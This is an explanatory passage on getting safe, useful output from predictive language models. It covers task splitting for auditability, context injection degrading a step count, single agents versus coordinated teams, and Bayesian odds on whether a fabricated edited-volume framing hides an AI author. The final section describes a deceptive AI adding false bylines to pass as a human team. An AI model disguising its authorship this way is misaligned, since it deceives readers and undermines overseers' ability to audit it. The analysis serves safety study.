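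They also think giving each call so little information improves safety, because a model with a narrow view of the world is easier to audit and control. It helps author inference in a similar way, because each call contained only one position and one simple request, even though a million correct moves together might look superhuman.

The researchers supplied the strategy, so the puzzle tests only whether models can carry out a plan. In preliminary work, they had models themselves divide multiplication problems into smaller parts, with promising results. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

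Even a perfect summary can be fragile. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept a count by writing it down and reading it back at every step. They kept this count more reliably than the running total in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, since they only had to add one each time. But inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the count far more than it damaged the other work in each step.

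### Work that does not divide cleanly

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams of agents on less tidy tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. They tested 260 configurations, keeping the prompts, tools and amount of computing the same. A single agent could draw on its whole history, while team members had to compress what they knew into messages, which lost information.

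The best kind of team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate questions. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on the planning task, where each step limits the next. Some of that loss came from the fixed budget, because computing used for messages was not available for planning.

The team that did well on financial analysis had a coordinator that collected and checked the other agents' work. Across the tasks, agents working in isolation amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, by the study's measure, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. This is a problem for splitting as a safety measure, because the coordinator reads the pieces together. The experiment measured performance, not what the agents inferred about authors, but it suggests that removing the shared view also removes a useful check for mistakes.

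The handbook falls between these tasks. Its chapters divide almost as cleanly as the financial questions and could stand alone with a modest loss of consistency. The parts that require a view of the whole, such as the introduction and any insight that connects several fields, are more like the planning task.

### Describing a plausible team

Another approach is to keep the chapters together and give the predictor an explanation of how people could have written them. The prompt could present the handbook as an edited volume, with ten bylines, a named editor and publication dates spread over six years. The bylines would explain the breadth, and the dates would allow time for editing. The model could read every earlier chapter while writing the next, so it could stay consistent and draw connections across fields. A perfectly uniform voice would still be evidence against this explanation, although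 a thorough editor would make it less surprising.

The description has to be believable. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training models on text labelled with its true date and web address, so that users could later specify a source by supplying such labels. They also suggest adding signed statements from experts who vouch for the work. But invented details can contradict the model's training data, for instance by naming a contributor who has never written about soil chemistry. The model may then treat the whole document as fiction or as a prompt. Supporting documents written by another AI could be more convincing, but the model might recognise that an AI wrote them.

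A false description may also give little protection against the author that matters most. In the earlier example, one human source in 100 was a thoroughly edited team, and such a team produced the handbook's breadth and unity one time in ten. If the predictor treated the description as fact, the chance of the handbook under human authorship would rise from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. But the predictor must also account for the description's origin. The chance that humans would produce both the description and the handbook is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is no better than before.

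The result then depends on how often an AI author would present its work as an edited volume:

| How often an AI would add this description | Likelihood ratio for an AI | Probability of a human source |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 9% |
| One time in ten | 100 | 50% |
| One time in 100, as often as humans | 10 | 91% |

These figures use prior odds of 1 to 99 and assume that the AI would certainly produce the handbook. The description is good evidence against an honest AI, which would rarely claim to be ten people, but a deceptive AI trying to pass for a human team would have good reason to add the bylines, the editor and the dates.
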